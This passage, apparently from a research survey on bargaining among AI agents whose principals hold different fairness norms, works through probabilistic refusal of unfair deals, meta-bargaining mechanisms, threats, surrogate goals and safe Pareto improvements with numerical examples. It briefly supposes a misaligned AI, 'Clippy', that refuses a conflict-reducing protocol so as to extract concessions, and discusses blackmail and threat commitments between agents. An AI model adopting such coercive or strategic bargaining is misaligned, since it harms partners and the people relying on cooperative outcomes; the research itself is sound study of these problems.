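| 4 | 8 | 75% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 60% | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The limit in each row is the proposer's gain under the fair deal divided by its gain under the deal it demands. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) recommends that the proposer's expected payoff fall slightly as its offers get worse for the responder. With $10 to divide, for example, the responder might accept $4 with 83% probability, which leaves the proposer with an expected $4.98 instead of the $5 from an even split.

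In the running game, suppose player 1's agent always plays B and player 2's agent considers S fair. If player 2's agent always gave way, player 1 would get 4. If it instead plays B slightly less than half the time, player 1 averages just under the 2 it would get from a match on S, so player 1's developer has no reason to prefer an agent that insists on B. Player 2 averages only about 0.5, but that is more than the 0 it would get by never playing B.

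People in laboratory experiments behave similarly but punish low offers more harshly. Yudkowsky notes that people playing the ultimatum game for $10 almost always accept $5 and reject lower offers more and more often. Because of these rejections, the proposer loses roughly 67 to 80 cents for each dollar they take off the offer, far more than is needed to deter low offers if everyone responds in the same way. People are also much more willing to accept $2 when they know the rules prevent the proposer from offering more.

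The same calculation applies to threats. Consider a game of Chicken in which each player loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, it loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2. If a partner instead commits to driving straight, the agent can swerve about 97% of the time, so that the partner averages just under 2. The agent then loses about 3.8 on average, compared with 1 if it always swerves and 100 if it never does. A small chance of a crash is enough to make the threat worse for the partner than the coin toss, because a crash would be so bad for it.

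### Giving each side what the other considers fair

In a reply to the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule that wastes less. Each agent states which deal it considers fair, then receives what the *other* considers fair for it. In the first example, the partner thinks the first agent should get 11, and the first agent thinks the partner should get 12, so the outcome is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). If (12, 12) and (11, 13) are both available, the agents could reach (11, 12) with a lottery that selects the first deal with probability 3/8, the second with probability 1/2 and a breakdown with probability 1/8.

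In the running game, a utilitarian player 1 considers (4, 1) fair and an egalitarian player 2 considers (2, 2) fair. Armstrong's rule gives them (2, 1), which they can reach by matching on B a third of the time, matching on S a third of the time and mismatching the remaining third. These payoffs equal the limits derived in the previous section for agents that do not reward insistence, so no rule that respects those limits can give either player more.

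If the agents swap principles, each tries to favour the other side, and Armstrong's rule requires payoffs of (4, 2), which the game cannot provide. Neither agent regards a match on B or on S as exploitation, so rules against exploitation don't help them choose between the two.

The main objection to Armstrong's rule is that an agent's statement of what is fair affects only its partner's payoff. If the partner claims that (10, 14) is fair instead of (11, 13), it still gets 12, while the first agent drops from 11 to 10. One commenter pointed out that each agent can therefore punish the other without losing anything itself. An agent with even a slight preference for hurting others would do so, and a purely self-interested one would have no reason not to. It could also threaten to change its statement unless the other agent made a concession. Armstrong agreed that blackmail was possible once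 agents could negotiate, but thought this was true of every system.

Yudkowsky's lists lower each side's payoff when it claims too much, so neither side can punish the other without losing something itself. In his example, the partner loses half a point for each point the agent loses. If the penalty is only a tenth of a point, the outcome is about (10.9, 11.9), and as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches Armstrong's (11, 12). A small penalty therefore seems to give most of the benefit of both rules.

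The size of the penalty matters more when the two sides' ideas of fairness differ greatly. The next table shows what each side gets when both claim more than half of 12 units.

| Each side claims | Armstrong's rule | Penalty of a tenth | Penalty of a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0 |

With the larger penalty, two agents that each claim 8 do no better than if they had refused to negotiate. Even Armstrong's rule wastes two thirds of the total when both agents claim 10. Yudkowsky claims only that agents should be able to meet somewhere in the middle unless one of them has a completely skewed idea of fairness. He suggests that an agent stop well short of the breakdown payoffs if the deals on its list become too lopsided.

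### A formal guarantee of overlap

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) generalizes this idea to any number of players. Each player has a set of outcomes that it does not count as exploitation. If these sets overlap, the players choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal within the overlap, meaning that no other outcome there would make one player better off without making another worse off.

To ensure that the sets overlap, Garrabrant requires each one to come from a map that meets three conditions. Given everyone's strategies, a player's map lists the strategies that the player could use without being exploited. An outcome is acceptable to the player if its current strategy is on that list, which makes the outcome a *fixed point* of the map. The list must never be empty, it must include every mixture of the strategies on it, and it must not change in a way that excludes the limit of a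 series of acceptable outcomes. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the players' maps, taken together, have a fixed point, which is an outcome acceptable to every player.

In Garrabrant's second example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probabilities p and q. Their payoffs are

U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q

so each gets 1 if both always cooperate and 0 if neither does. Each player thinks it should have to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to get at least a tenth of a unit less than 0.8. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome only if

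0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁)

and player 2 applies the same test with the payoffs exchanged. The best outcome that passes both tests is symmetric, so both players get the same payoff u, and both tests hold with equality:

0.8 − u = 0.1(1.1 − u)

This gives u = 0.69/0.9 = 23/30, or about 0.77. The players lose 23% of what they would get from full cooperation because each thinks it deserves 10% more. Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8 each, so the penalty accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.23 loss.

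The theorem guarantees that the agents have a mutually acceptable outcome, but that outcome may be no better than a breakdown. In the running game, suppose player 1's agent accepts only outcomes in which it plays B, and player 2's agent accepts only those in which it plays S. Both maps meet Garrabrant's conditions because each always lists the same single strategy. The sets of acceptable outcomes overlap only at a mismatch, which gives both players nothing.

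The final step may also fail to narrow the overlap to one outcome. Garrabrant allows an arbitrary choice among those that remain, but separately trained agents could choose differently. A companion post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series shows that a bystander can cause this problem. Suppose a third player has no actions and receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. Anything that helps the first two players now hurts the third, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal. If the first two players each insist on cooperating no more often than the other, mutual defection becomes as valid a choice as mutual cooperation. The post proposes a more general method for handling such bystanders.

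### Knowing what is fair and what it costs

Under all these rules, each agent must start with an idea of a fair deal. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and asks readers to imagine a "magical" solution that supplies one. He also accepts that there is no standard way to compare different people's payoffs. The lack of a standard affects which deal an agent considers fair, as it did for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, but not the acceptance probability once the agent has chosen. That probability depends on the ratio of the proposer's fair gain to its demanded gain, which stays the same if all the proposer's payoffs are multiplied by four.

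The ratio depends on the partner's true gains over the disagreement point, which an agent can easily misjudge. In the earlier sale of a component worth 100 to the buyer, suppose the buyer believes the component costs the seller 60 to make and considers 80 a fair price. If the seller demands 90, its apparent gain is 30 instead of 20, so the buyer should accept with a probability just under 2/3.

If the component actually costs 70, this policy rewards the seller for asking for more:

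| Price | Accept with probability just under | Seller expects about |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 90 | 67% | 13.3 |
| 100 | 50% | 15.0 |

A breakdown hurts the seller less than the buyer thinks, so the buyer's refusals are too rare to deter high demands. The same would be true if the seller could make the component for 60 but had another customer willing to pay 70. Yudkowsky warns that selling a buyer half as many goods at an unfairly low price does not punish it if another seller will do the same, because the buyer still gets the full quantity for less than the fair price.

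The opposite mistake is safer but also costs money. If the buyer believes the seller's cost is 70 when it is really 60, it considers 85 fair, and the seller does best by asking for exactly that. The seller gains 25 instead of 20 but has no reason to demand more. An agent that is unsure of its partner's costs can protect itself by refusing more often, but it then loses more deals with partners that honestly disagree.

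### Whether the partner responds to the policy

Refusing unfair deals deters a partner only if the partner can predict the refusals and changes its demands in response. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that nothing guarantees this. An agent that follows the probabilistic rule avoids adjusting its idea of fairness to its partner's so that the partner can't exploit it. For the same reason, the partner may commit to a high demand without considering the agent's policy. That commitment can be a good gamble if many of the agents the partner expects to meet will give in, even though it sometimes leads to conflict.

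A few soft agents can make an unfair offer worthwhile. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, most responders accept $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, so a proposer that offers $3 expects $4.90, less than the $5 from an equal split. If some responders accept $3 with 90% probability, the proposer expects $6.30 from them. A proposer that can't tell the two kinds apart therefore expects more from offering $3 than from an equal split if more than one responder in 14 is softer.

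A related problem with Yudkowsky's lists is that one agent may refuse to use them. DiGiovanni agrees that the lists avoid conflict without rewarding larger demands if both agents use them. But in his example, a misaligned AI called Clippy expects an aligned AI called Friendly to back down if they don't use the lists. Agreeing to use them would make conflict less damaging, which might encourage Friendly to demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need evidence of what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is hard to provide.

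Agents may also be able to choose what they learn about each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* describes agents that can open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. An agent that expects its counterpart to have a policy of refusing unfair deals might therefore prefer not to check.

One response is to treat a partner that has made itself unresponsive like any other partner making the same demand. Yudkowsky says that an agent facing a robot built to reject anything below $9 out of $10 should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that nobody gains by building such robots. The agent should still accept a poor harvest from a field, because nobody designed the field to extract a concession. Developers who expect others to follow this rule have less reason to deploy stubborn agents. However, the rule doesn't save the deal when a stubborn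 agent already exists. Yudkowsky also notes that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice.

### More than two parties

With three or more parties, a refusal may also hurt those who made no unfair demand. Suppose three agents are dividing 12 units and two of them consider 4 each fair. The third demands 6 and offers the others 3 each, and the deal needs everyone's consent. To keep the third agent's expected share just below 4, the others should let the deal through just under 2/3 of the time.

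If each responder independently accepts with probability 2/3, both accept only 4/9 of the time. The third agent then expects about 2.7, but each responder expects only 1.3 instead of 2. The responders could avoid this by using one shared random draw, or by each accepting about 82% of the time. Either method requires them to agree on a policy in advance, and they may also disagree about what is fair. A commenter on the 2013 post asked whether such negotiations should let some players get more than is fair at others' expense, and the two-player rule does not settle this question.

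### Recovering what refusals waste

The outcomes in this section all leave some value unused by design. Yudkowsky proposed probabilistic acceptance in response to Armstrong's proof that no bargaining rule can both always select a Pareto-optimal outcome and give agents no reason to lie about their payoffs.

The *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction, is a later bargaining rule that gives up some of this protection to avoid the waste. It starts from the outcome two agents would reach if each made the most self-serving claim it could and left the other only what remained. It then moves them to a Pareto-optimal outcome and splits the gain evenly.

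In the running game, the most self-serving claims are (4, 1) for player 1 and (2, 2) for player 2, so the starting point is (2, 1), the same as under Armstrong's rule. Along the line between the two matches, player 1 loses two points for each point player 2 gains, so an even split counts one of player 2's points as worth two of player 1's. Player 1 therefore gains 1 and player 2 gains 0.5, which gives (3, 1.5), the fair coin toss that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules also select.

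The ROSE value is partly resistant to threats. If a player is given a button that destroys some of the other's payoff, whatever the other does, the result doesn't change. But a player can still gain from a conditional threat, such as a move that hurts its partner unless the partner gives way. The gain depends on how much the threatening player benefits from the concession rather than on how much harm it could do.

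A player can also gain by lying, as Armstrong's proof implies. If player 2 convinces player 1 that a match on B gives player 2 a payoff of −1, which is worse than a mismatch, player 1 can no longer claim B every time. The rule then selects B only a third of the time, and player 2's true average payoff rises from 1.5 to about 1.67.

Agents would also have to agree to use the ROSE value. Even then, they could favour different outcomes, because some games have several ROSE points. One suggestion is to treat the choice between those points as a new bargaining problem and apply the rule again, but it is unclear what should happen if the agents disagree at that stage. Safe Pareto improvements, covered in a later section, are meant to reduce the harm from disagreement without requiring agents to settle what is fair first.

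## Procedures for settling on one bargaining solution

Two agents that disagree about what is fair might still accept a common procedure for combining their views. Economists call the study of such procedures *meta-bargaining*. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome from each bargaining problem, like the four rules compared earlier. In meta-bargaining, each party names a bargaining solution, and a *mechanism* uses the two solutions to determine an outcome.

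The first model of this kind appeared in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986). It works as follows:

1. Each player applies the rule it named to the set of possible outcomes and demands the payoff that the rule gives it.
2. If both demands can be met together, each player gets what it demanded.
3. If not, the mechanism removes every outcome that gives either player more than it demanded. The players then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes and make new demands.

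If this goes on forever, the players get the payoffs that their demands approach, provided both can be met. Otherwise they get their disagreement payoffs.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree in the running game, so this example uses the earlier version in which a regulator forbids any arrangement that gives player 1 more than 3 on average. In that version, the Nash rule selects (3, 1.5) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects about (2.57, 1.71). Suppose player 1 names the Nash rule and player 2 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

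| Round | Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.55 |
| Limit | 3 | 1.50 |

If player 1 gets 3, at most 1.5 is left for player 2, so the first demands are incompatible. The mechanism then removes all outcomes that give player 2 more than 1.71. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on each player's highest available payoff, and player 2's has fallen from 2 to 1.71, so its next demand is lower. Player 1's demand doesn't change because the Nash rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so removing other outcomes has no effect as long as (3, 1.5) is still available.

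Naming the Nash rule is the equilibrium choice. If player 2 names it, player 2 keeps demanding 1.5, and player 1 can get at most 3, which it gets by naming the Nash rule too. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so neither gains by switching. If both named the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, player 1 could raise its payoff from 2.57 to 3 by switching to the Nash rule.

The argument assumes that each agent names the rule that benefits it most. Agents that instead name the rules they believe in still reach an outcome, but in this example it is the Nash outcome, and the agent that believes in the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes all the concessions.

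### Rules that never concede

Van Damme's procedure does not allow every bargaining solution, as Trockel (2002) points out in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*. Van Damme's conclusion holds only if the utilitarian and egalitarian rules are excluded. Both satisfy independence, so a player that names either one can also repeat the same demand forever. The table shows what would happen in the running game, without the regulator's limit, if the procedure allowed these two rules.

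| Player 1 names | Player 2 names utilitarian | Player 2 names Nash | Player 2 names egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Nash | 3, 1 | 3, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| Egalitarian | 2, 1 | 2, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

When player 1 names the utilitarian rule and player 2 names the egalitarian rule, player 1 demands 4 and player 2 demands 2. Neither demand removes any outcomes, because no outcome gives player 1 more than 4 or player 2 more than 2. The second round is therefore identical to the first, and the players end up with nothing. All three entries on the diagonal, where both players name the same rule, are equilibria, so the procedure no longer singles out the Nash rule. Admitting only rules that don't depend on the units of payoffs would exclude both the utilitarian and egalitarian rules.

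That is a serious limitation here, since the clash between those two rules is the main example of normative disagreement. The procedure does improve on direct play when each agent's principle favours the other side. The principals then get (2, 1) instead of nothing, because two modest demands are compatible.

A player that names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoids the deadlocks by conceding, but its concessions can be exploited. If player 1 keeps demanding 4 on utilitarian grounds, player 2 lowers its demand from 1.5 towards 1. Norm-adaptive agents face the same trade-off between flexibility and exploitability.

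### Repairs and rival mechanisms

Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, shows that van Damme's mechanism can produce outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal when players make modest demands. In the regulated game, suppose player 1 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and player 2 names the Nash rule. Their demands of 2.57 and 1.5 are compatible, so the mechanism stops there, even though (3, 1.5) was available and would have been better for player 1 without hurting player 2. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified mechanism that still supports the Nash rule and has several properties the original lacks.

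Trockel removes the restriction on which rules the parties can name and extends the result to any number of players. His mechanism also supports the Nash rule.

Other mechanisms support different rules. The economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's mechanism so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule becomes the only optimal choice. Chun's version can give outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal, which Naeve-Steinweg corrected in *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes another modification of Chun's work, under which only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every game.

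Other mechanisms start from what the two rules have in common and build on it. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) raises the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome. A simple version guarantees each player the smaller of the two payoffs that the named rules give it. These guarantees become the new disagreement point, and the players apply their rules again.

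In the running game, the utilitarian rule selects (4, 1) and the egalitarian rule selects (2, 2), so the first guarantees are 2 and 1. With these guarantees as the new disagreement point, the egalitarian rule equalizes gains at about (2.67, 1.67), while the utilitarian rule still selects (4, 1). The guarantees rise to 2.67 and 1, then to 3.11 and 1, and eventually reach (4, 1). The agents avoid a breakdown, but the egalitarian agent gets no concession, regardless of which player named which rule. This happens because only the egalitarian rule's selection depends on the disagreement point.

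If the rules are Nash and egalitarian instead, both depend on the disagreement point, and the same steps lead to a compromise of (2.4, 1.8). Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) also use mutual concessions in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*. They show that their mechanism yields the Nash outcome when the agents hold a particular pair of opposed egalitarian criteria, so two agents can reach the outcome of a rule that neither proposed.

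Small changes to a procedure can also change the result. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) analyses a negotiation in which players make claims, may revise them, and can end with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Self-interested players reach the Nash outcome if they can't revise any claims and the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome if they can revise all of them.

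The choice of mechanism therefore largely decides which principle prevails. In the running game, player 1's principal would prefer the mechanism that leads to (4, 1), and player 2's principal would prefer one that supports the egalitarian rule and leads to (2, 2). This is the regress described earlier, except that the parties now disagree about mechanisms instead of welfare functions. They could agree to rule out mechanisms that break down or waste payoffs, since neither side benefits from those, but several would remain.

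### Three procedures for dividing a bankrupt estate

The effect of the mechanism is easiest to see in *claims problems*, where several people have valid claims to more money than there is. Suppose a bankrupt firm has 60 left and owes 80 to one creditor and 40 to another. Three traditional rules divide the money differently:

- Equal awards gives each creditor 30.
- The proportional rule gives them 40 and 20.
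- Equal losses gives them 50 and 10, so that each loses 30.

*On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti, 2009) studies three procedures in which each claimant names a rule. In the next table, each creditor names the rule that favours them, which is equal losses for the larger creditor and equal awards for the smaller one.

| Procedure | What happens while the rules disagree | Final division |
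|---|---|---|
| Diminishing claims | Each claim falls to the most that either rule gives that creditor | 30, 30 |
| Proportional concessions | The creditors divide half the money in proportion to their claims, then apply their rules to the rest | 40, 20 |
| Unanimous concessions | Each creditor receives the least that either rule gives it, then both apply their rules to the rest | 50, 10 |

Under diminishing claims, for example, the claims fall from 80 and 40 to 50 and 30. Dividing the losses equally would then give 40 and 20, and the next claims are 40 and 30. As the claims get closer together, the two rules converge on an equal split. Under proportional concessions, the outcome follows a rule that neither creditor named.

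Herrero and colleagues had 300 students play games based on these procedures. The students quickly settled on the rule that each procedure favours, often in the first few rounds. This is weak evidence of what they considered fair, because in each game one player could force that outcome by naming the right rule.

A fourth game tested this more directly. Claimants were paid according to the rule they named only if a majority named it, so they had a reason to coordinate, but the procedure did not favour any particular rule. Claimants overwhelmingly chose the proportional rule, especially when the instructions described the game as a bankruptcy. When 164 other students decided similar cases as impartial arbitrators, about 90% of them mostly chose the proportional rule.

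The agreement between players and arbitrators is encouraging, but it may depend on the setting. Herrero and colleagues describe an independent 2004 study by Gächter and Riedl in which people also favoured the proportional rule in a questionnaire, but pairs who negotiated freely reached agreements closer to equal awards. The running game also lacks the obvious basis for a proportional division that claims provide.

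### Agreement between developers

Stastny and colleagues say the best case is for all principals to agree on the same welfare function. Two developers could agree on one before deployment without a meta-bargaining mechanism. In the running game, the agreement would be self-enforcing, because either developer would lose by switching alone. In games where an agent could gain by defecting, the agents would also need to detect and punish violations.

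A rule for many future deals may be easier to agree on than a rule for one. Suppose two companies will play the running game repeatedly, each as player 1 in half the games and player 2 in the other half. This could happen if they sometimes buy spare capacity from each other and sometimes sell it.

| Rule for all games | Average payoff to each company |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2.5 |
| Nash | 2.25 |
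| Egalitarian | 2 |

Both companies now prefer the utilitarian rule, and neither has to compare its payoffs with the other's. This holds even if they don't play each role equally often, as long as each is player 1 in more than a third of the games. The argument resembles Harsanyi's about having an equal chance of being anyone, except that the companies really will occupy both positions. It doesn't help the component maker from the first section, because that company is always the seller.

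When roles are fixed, developers might look for a standard rule that neither chose. The Nash rule is a natural candidate because several models of self-interested bargaining lead to it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a model in which players are impatient because negotiations might break down at each step. As the chance of a breakdown approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

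However, these models predict what bargainers will get, which isn't necessarily what they should get. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) observes that the Nash rule tends to respond more strongly to a player's bargaining advantage than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does. It also cites some experimental evidence that people prefer outcomes closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

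It is also unclear which rule is easiest to maintain as a social norm. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) studies societies in which people can impose outcomes that violate a norm, but at a cost. Depending on the assumptions, the easiest norm to sustain can be the Nash rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of the money.

The developers would also have to agree on details that a rule's name doesn't specify, including the units of payoffs, the source of any shared random signal and the disagreement point. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), a mediator runs the bargaining and assigns each agent a penalty if they fail to agree. Such penalties can change the result. In the running game, if player 2 loses one point when bargaining fails and player 1 loses nothing, the Nash rule selects (4, 1) instead of (3, 1.5). Developers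 who disagree about fairness could therefore end up disagreeing about penalties.

An agreement between developers is useful only if their agents follow it, and the earlier experiments suggest that the agents may not. Developers could catch some failures by exchanging test versions of their agents and running cross-play before deployment and after each upgrade.

### Deliberating about axioms

Stastny and colleagues also suggest that future work could train agents to deliberate together about the principles they should use. The agents might discuss the axioms behind different bargaining solutions to resolve their disagreement. They did not test this idea in the 2021 paper.

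The agents could find through such a discussion that they don't need to settle every disagreement. Suppose one agent favours the Nash rule because it accepts independence, and the other favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule because it accepts individual monotonicity. In the running game, they don't need to choose between these axioms, because both rules select the fair coin toss.

A utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent would have a harder time agreeing. Of the axioms compared earlier, they differ only over monotonicity, which here concerns whether player 2 may end up worse off because an option has improved for player 1. The egalitarian agent thinks the improvement shouldn't leave player 2 worse off. The utilitarian agent can reply that player 1 gains more than player 2 loses. Stating the disagreement this way makes it more precise but doesn't give either agent a reason to change its mind.

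Different sets of axioms can also lead to the same rule. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes a way to derive the Nash rule using *multilateral stability* instead of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Multilateral stability is the condition that the outcome should stay the same if some players' payoffs are held fixed and the others renegotiate. An agent that rejects independence might accept this condition and so still arrive at the Nash rule. But the condition adds nothing when there are only two players, because fixing one player's payoff leaves the other with nobody to negotiate with.

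Agents could also argue for axioms strategically. An agent that can work out which axioms lead to which payoffs has a reason to defend those that benefit its principal, and the discussion then becomes another way for each agent to name the solution it prefers. Developers could reduce this problem by having the agents deliberate before they learn which side they will represent. Developers could also check whether an agent defends the same axioms after its role is reversed.

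Even sincere deliberation requires at least one agent to be open to changing its mind, and a partner that is better at arguing or more stubborn could exploit that openness.

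## Limiting the damage when no agreement on fairness is reached

Agents that can't agree on a welfare function, or on a procedure for choosing one, may still be able to agree on what happens when their demands clash. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Typically, each side keeps its demands, and the change reduces the harm when those demands clash.

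Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both representatives send armies, which leaves them with this game:

| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 refrains |
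|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both representatives demand the desert, they fight a war, and each country gets −5. The countries could forbid their representatives to send armies, so that competing demands would give each country 1 instead. But the representatives might then make more demands, because a clash would be much less bad. So the countries also tell them to treat an unarmed clash as if it were worth −5. The representatives now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country gets 1, and the other outcomes don't change.

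This argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely a war was. It assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way, and that they ignore any option that is worse whatever the other side does. Each country's instructions must also be conditional on the other country giving matching ones, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

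### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

An agent can also redirect threats towards something harmless. Its developer can give it a *surrogate goal*, a goal meant to attract threats that would otherwise target what the principal really cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

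Suppose a buyer's agent threatens to spend 5 to cause a seller 50 in damage unless the seller lowers its price. The seller's developer has built the seller's agent to respond in the same way to a threat to delete a worthless file, and deleting the file would cost the buyer only 4. The buyer does better by threatening the file, because it gets the same concessions and spends less if it carries out the threat. If the seller's agent refuses, the seller loses a worthless file instead of 50.

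The agent has to give way to the threat against the file as often as it would to the original threat. If it gave way less often, the buyer would return to the original threat, and if it gave way more often, the seller would lose more in concessions.

In a *simulated conflict*, the agents make their usual demands, but if those demands clash, they simulate a fight instead of having one. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, country A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. On average, a war is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. Awarding the territory by a lottery with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both gain 20 and A keeps its advantage. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes a lottery of this kind and notes that it assumes common knowledge of the odds.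 Countries on the brink of war may well disagree about those odds.

### Two worked fallbacks

Suppose two agents have to divide 100, and the only possible deals are 60–40 and 40–60. If both insist on 60, they destroy the whole amount. They could agree in advance that a clash will instead give each of them 40 on average, which is what each would have got by conceding. For example, they could toss a coin to choose between the two deals 80% of the time and destroy everything the other 20%. They would then waste 20 on average instead of 100.

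In the running game, player 1's worst Pareto-optimal outcome is a match on S, which gives it 2, and player 2's is a match on B, which gives it 1. This makes the fallback (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). The agents can reach it with the same lottery as under Armstrong's rule.

A fair coin toss between the two matches would give the players (3, 1.5), which is better for both than a fallback of (2, 1). But if every clash led to the coin toss, player 1 would get at least 3 by insisting on B, compared with 2 by conceding to S. With the (2, 1) fallback, neither player gets more from a clash than from conceding.

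How much this kind of fallback helps depends on which deals are possible. If the agents could divide the 100 in any way, the worst Pareto-optimal deal for each would be to get nothing, so the fallback would be (0, 0), the same as destroying everything. The fallback would still help if a clash did additional harm. In an example from the full version of the summary by Macé and colleagues, two countries can divide a territory in any way, but each would lose 50 in a war. A fallback of zero would save both from that loss.

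### Whether an agent would adopt a fallback by itself

Everyone may benefit from a fallback without any one agent having a reason to offer it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this problem with players that submit computer programs to bargain for them. The programs can read each other's code and proceed as follows:

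1. Each program has a default way of bargaining, and it works out what would happen if all of them followed their defaults.
2. If the result would be wasteful, each program names a set of better outcomes that it would accept.
3. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap that is Pareto-optimal within it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

Suppose player 1's default in the running game is B and player 2's is S. Player 1's program can offer to accept any outcome that gives player 1 at least 2 and player 2 exactly 1. Player 2's program can offer to accept any outcome that gives player 2 at least 1 and player 1 exactly 2. The only outcome both programs would accept is (2, 1).

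Player 1 seems to risk nothing by making this offer. If player 2's program accepts none of these outcomes, the result is the same as before. If it accepts one, player 1 gets at least 2 instead of 0. Player 2 gets only 1, the same as if it had conceded, so the offer doesn't reward it for insisting on S.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, given certain beliefs, each player expects to do at least as well with such an offer as without it. If all players make one, each gets at least its worst Pareto-optimal payoff. They also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more, even over many rounds. Player 1 may expect player 2 to accept B eventually while player 2 expects player 1 to accept S, so both hold out.

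The theorem assumes that each player wants to maximise its own payoff, but an agent may care about a welfare function instead. For a utilitarian agent, the worst Pareto-optimal outcome in the running game is a match on S, which scores 4. For an egalitarian agent, it is a match on B, which scores 1. Payoffs of (3, 1) give the agents these scores, so the fallback would be (3, 1) instead of (2, 1). The fallback would be the same if the agents swapped places, so it also covers agents whose principles favour the other side.

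The result depends on three further assumptions:

- **Simultaneous commitment.** The players choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) drops this assumption and lets agents make partial commitments over time, but leaves most of the model's implications for later work.
- **Verifiable conditional behaviour.** Each player must be able to check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Otherwise, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is demanding more because player 1 offered a fallback.
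- **Beliefs about punishment.** Each player must be certain that the other won't bargain harder in response to the offer.

Macé and colleagues originally called the assumption about beliefs mild. A July 2026 update to their summary calls it "arguably strong" and acknowledges a flaw that Lukas Finnveden found in the argument. Suppose player 2 would have accepted the fair coin toss, which pays it 1.5. Without a fallback, it risks losing all of that by holding out for S. If player 1's program always offers (2, 1), player 2 risks losing only 0.5, so it may hold out. Player 1 would then get 2 instead of 3.

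The suggested fix is to offer the fallback only to partners that don't bargain harder because of it. The update calls this promising but uncertain.

### When a fallback encourages higher demands

A fallback can also change which agents principals deploy. In the example with 60–40 and 40–60 deals, suppose each principal can deploy an agent that insists on 60 or one that is willing to concede. If both agents are willing to concede, they toss a coin and average 50 each. The table shows one principal's payoff.

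| Principal's agent | Partner insists | Partner concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Insists, no fallback | 0 | 60 |
| Insists, fallback of 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Concedes | 40 | 50 |

Without the fallback, a principal should deploy an insistent agent only if the partner is more than 80% likely to concede. In the equilibrium where principals choose at random, each expects 48. With the fallback, insisting is never worse than conceding and is sometimes better, so both principals deploy insistent agents and each gets 40 instead of 48. Adding the fallback is safe only if it doesn't affect the agents' demands.

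*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two conditions that might prevent this. The first is *participation independence*, which means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if its partner had not joined the SPI. The partner then has no reason to fear that joining will weaken its position. Agents that commit simultaneously meet this condition automatically, because their demands can't depend on whether the partner joins.

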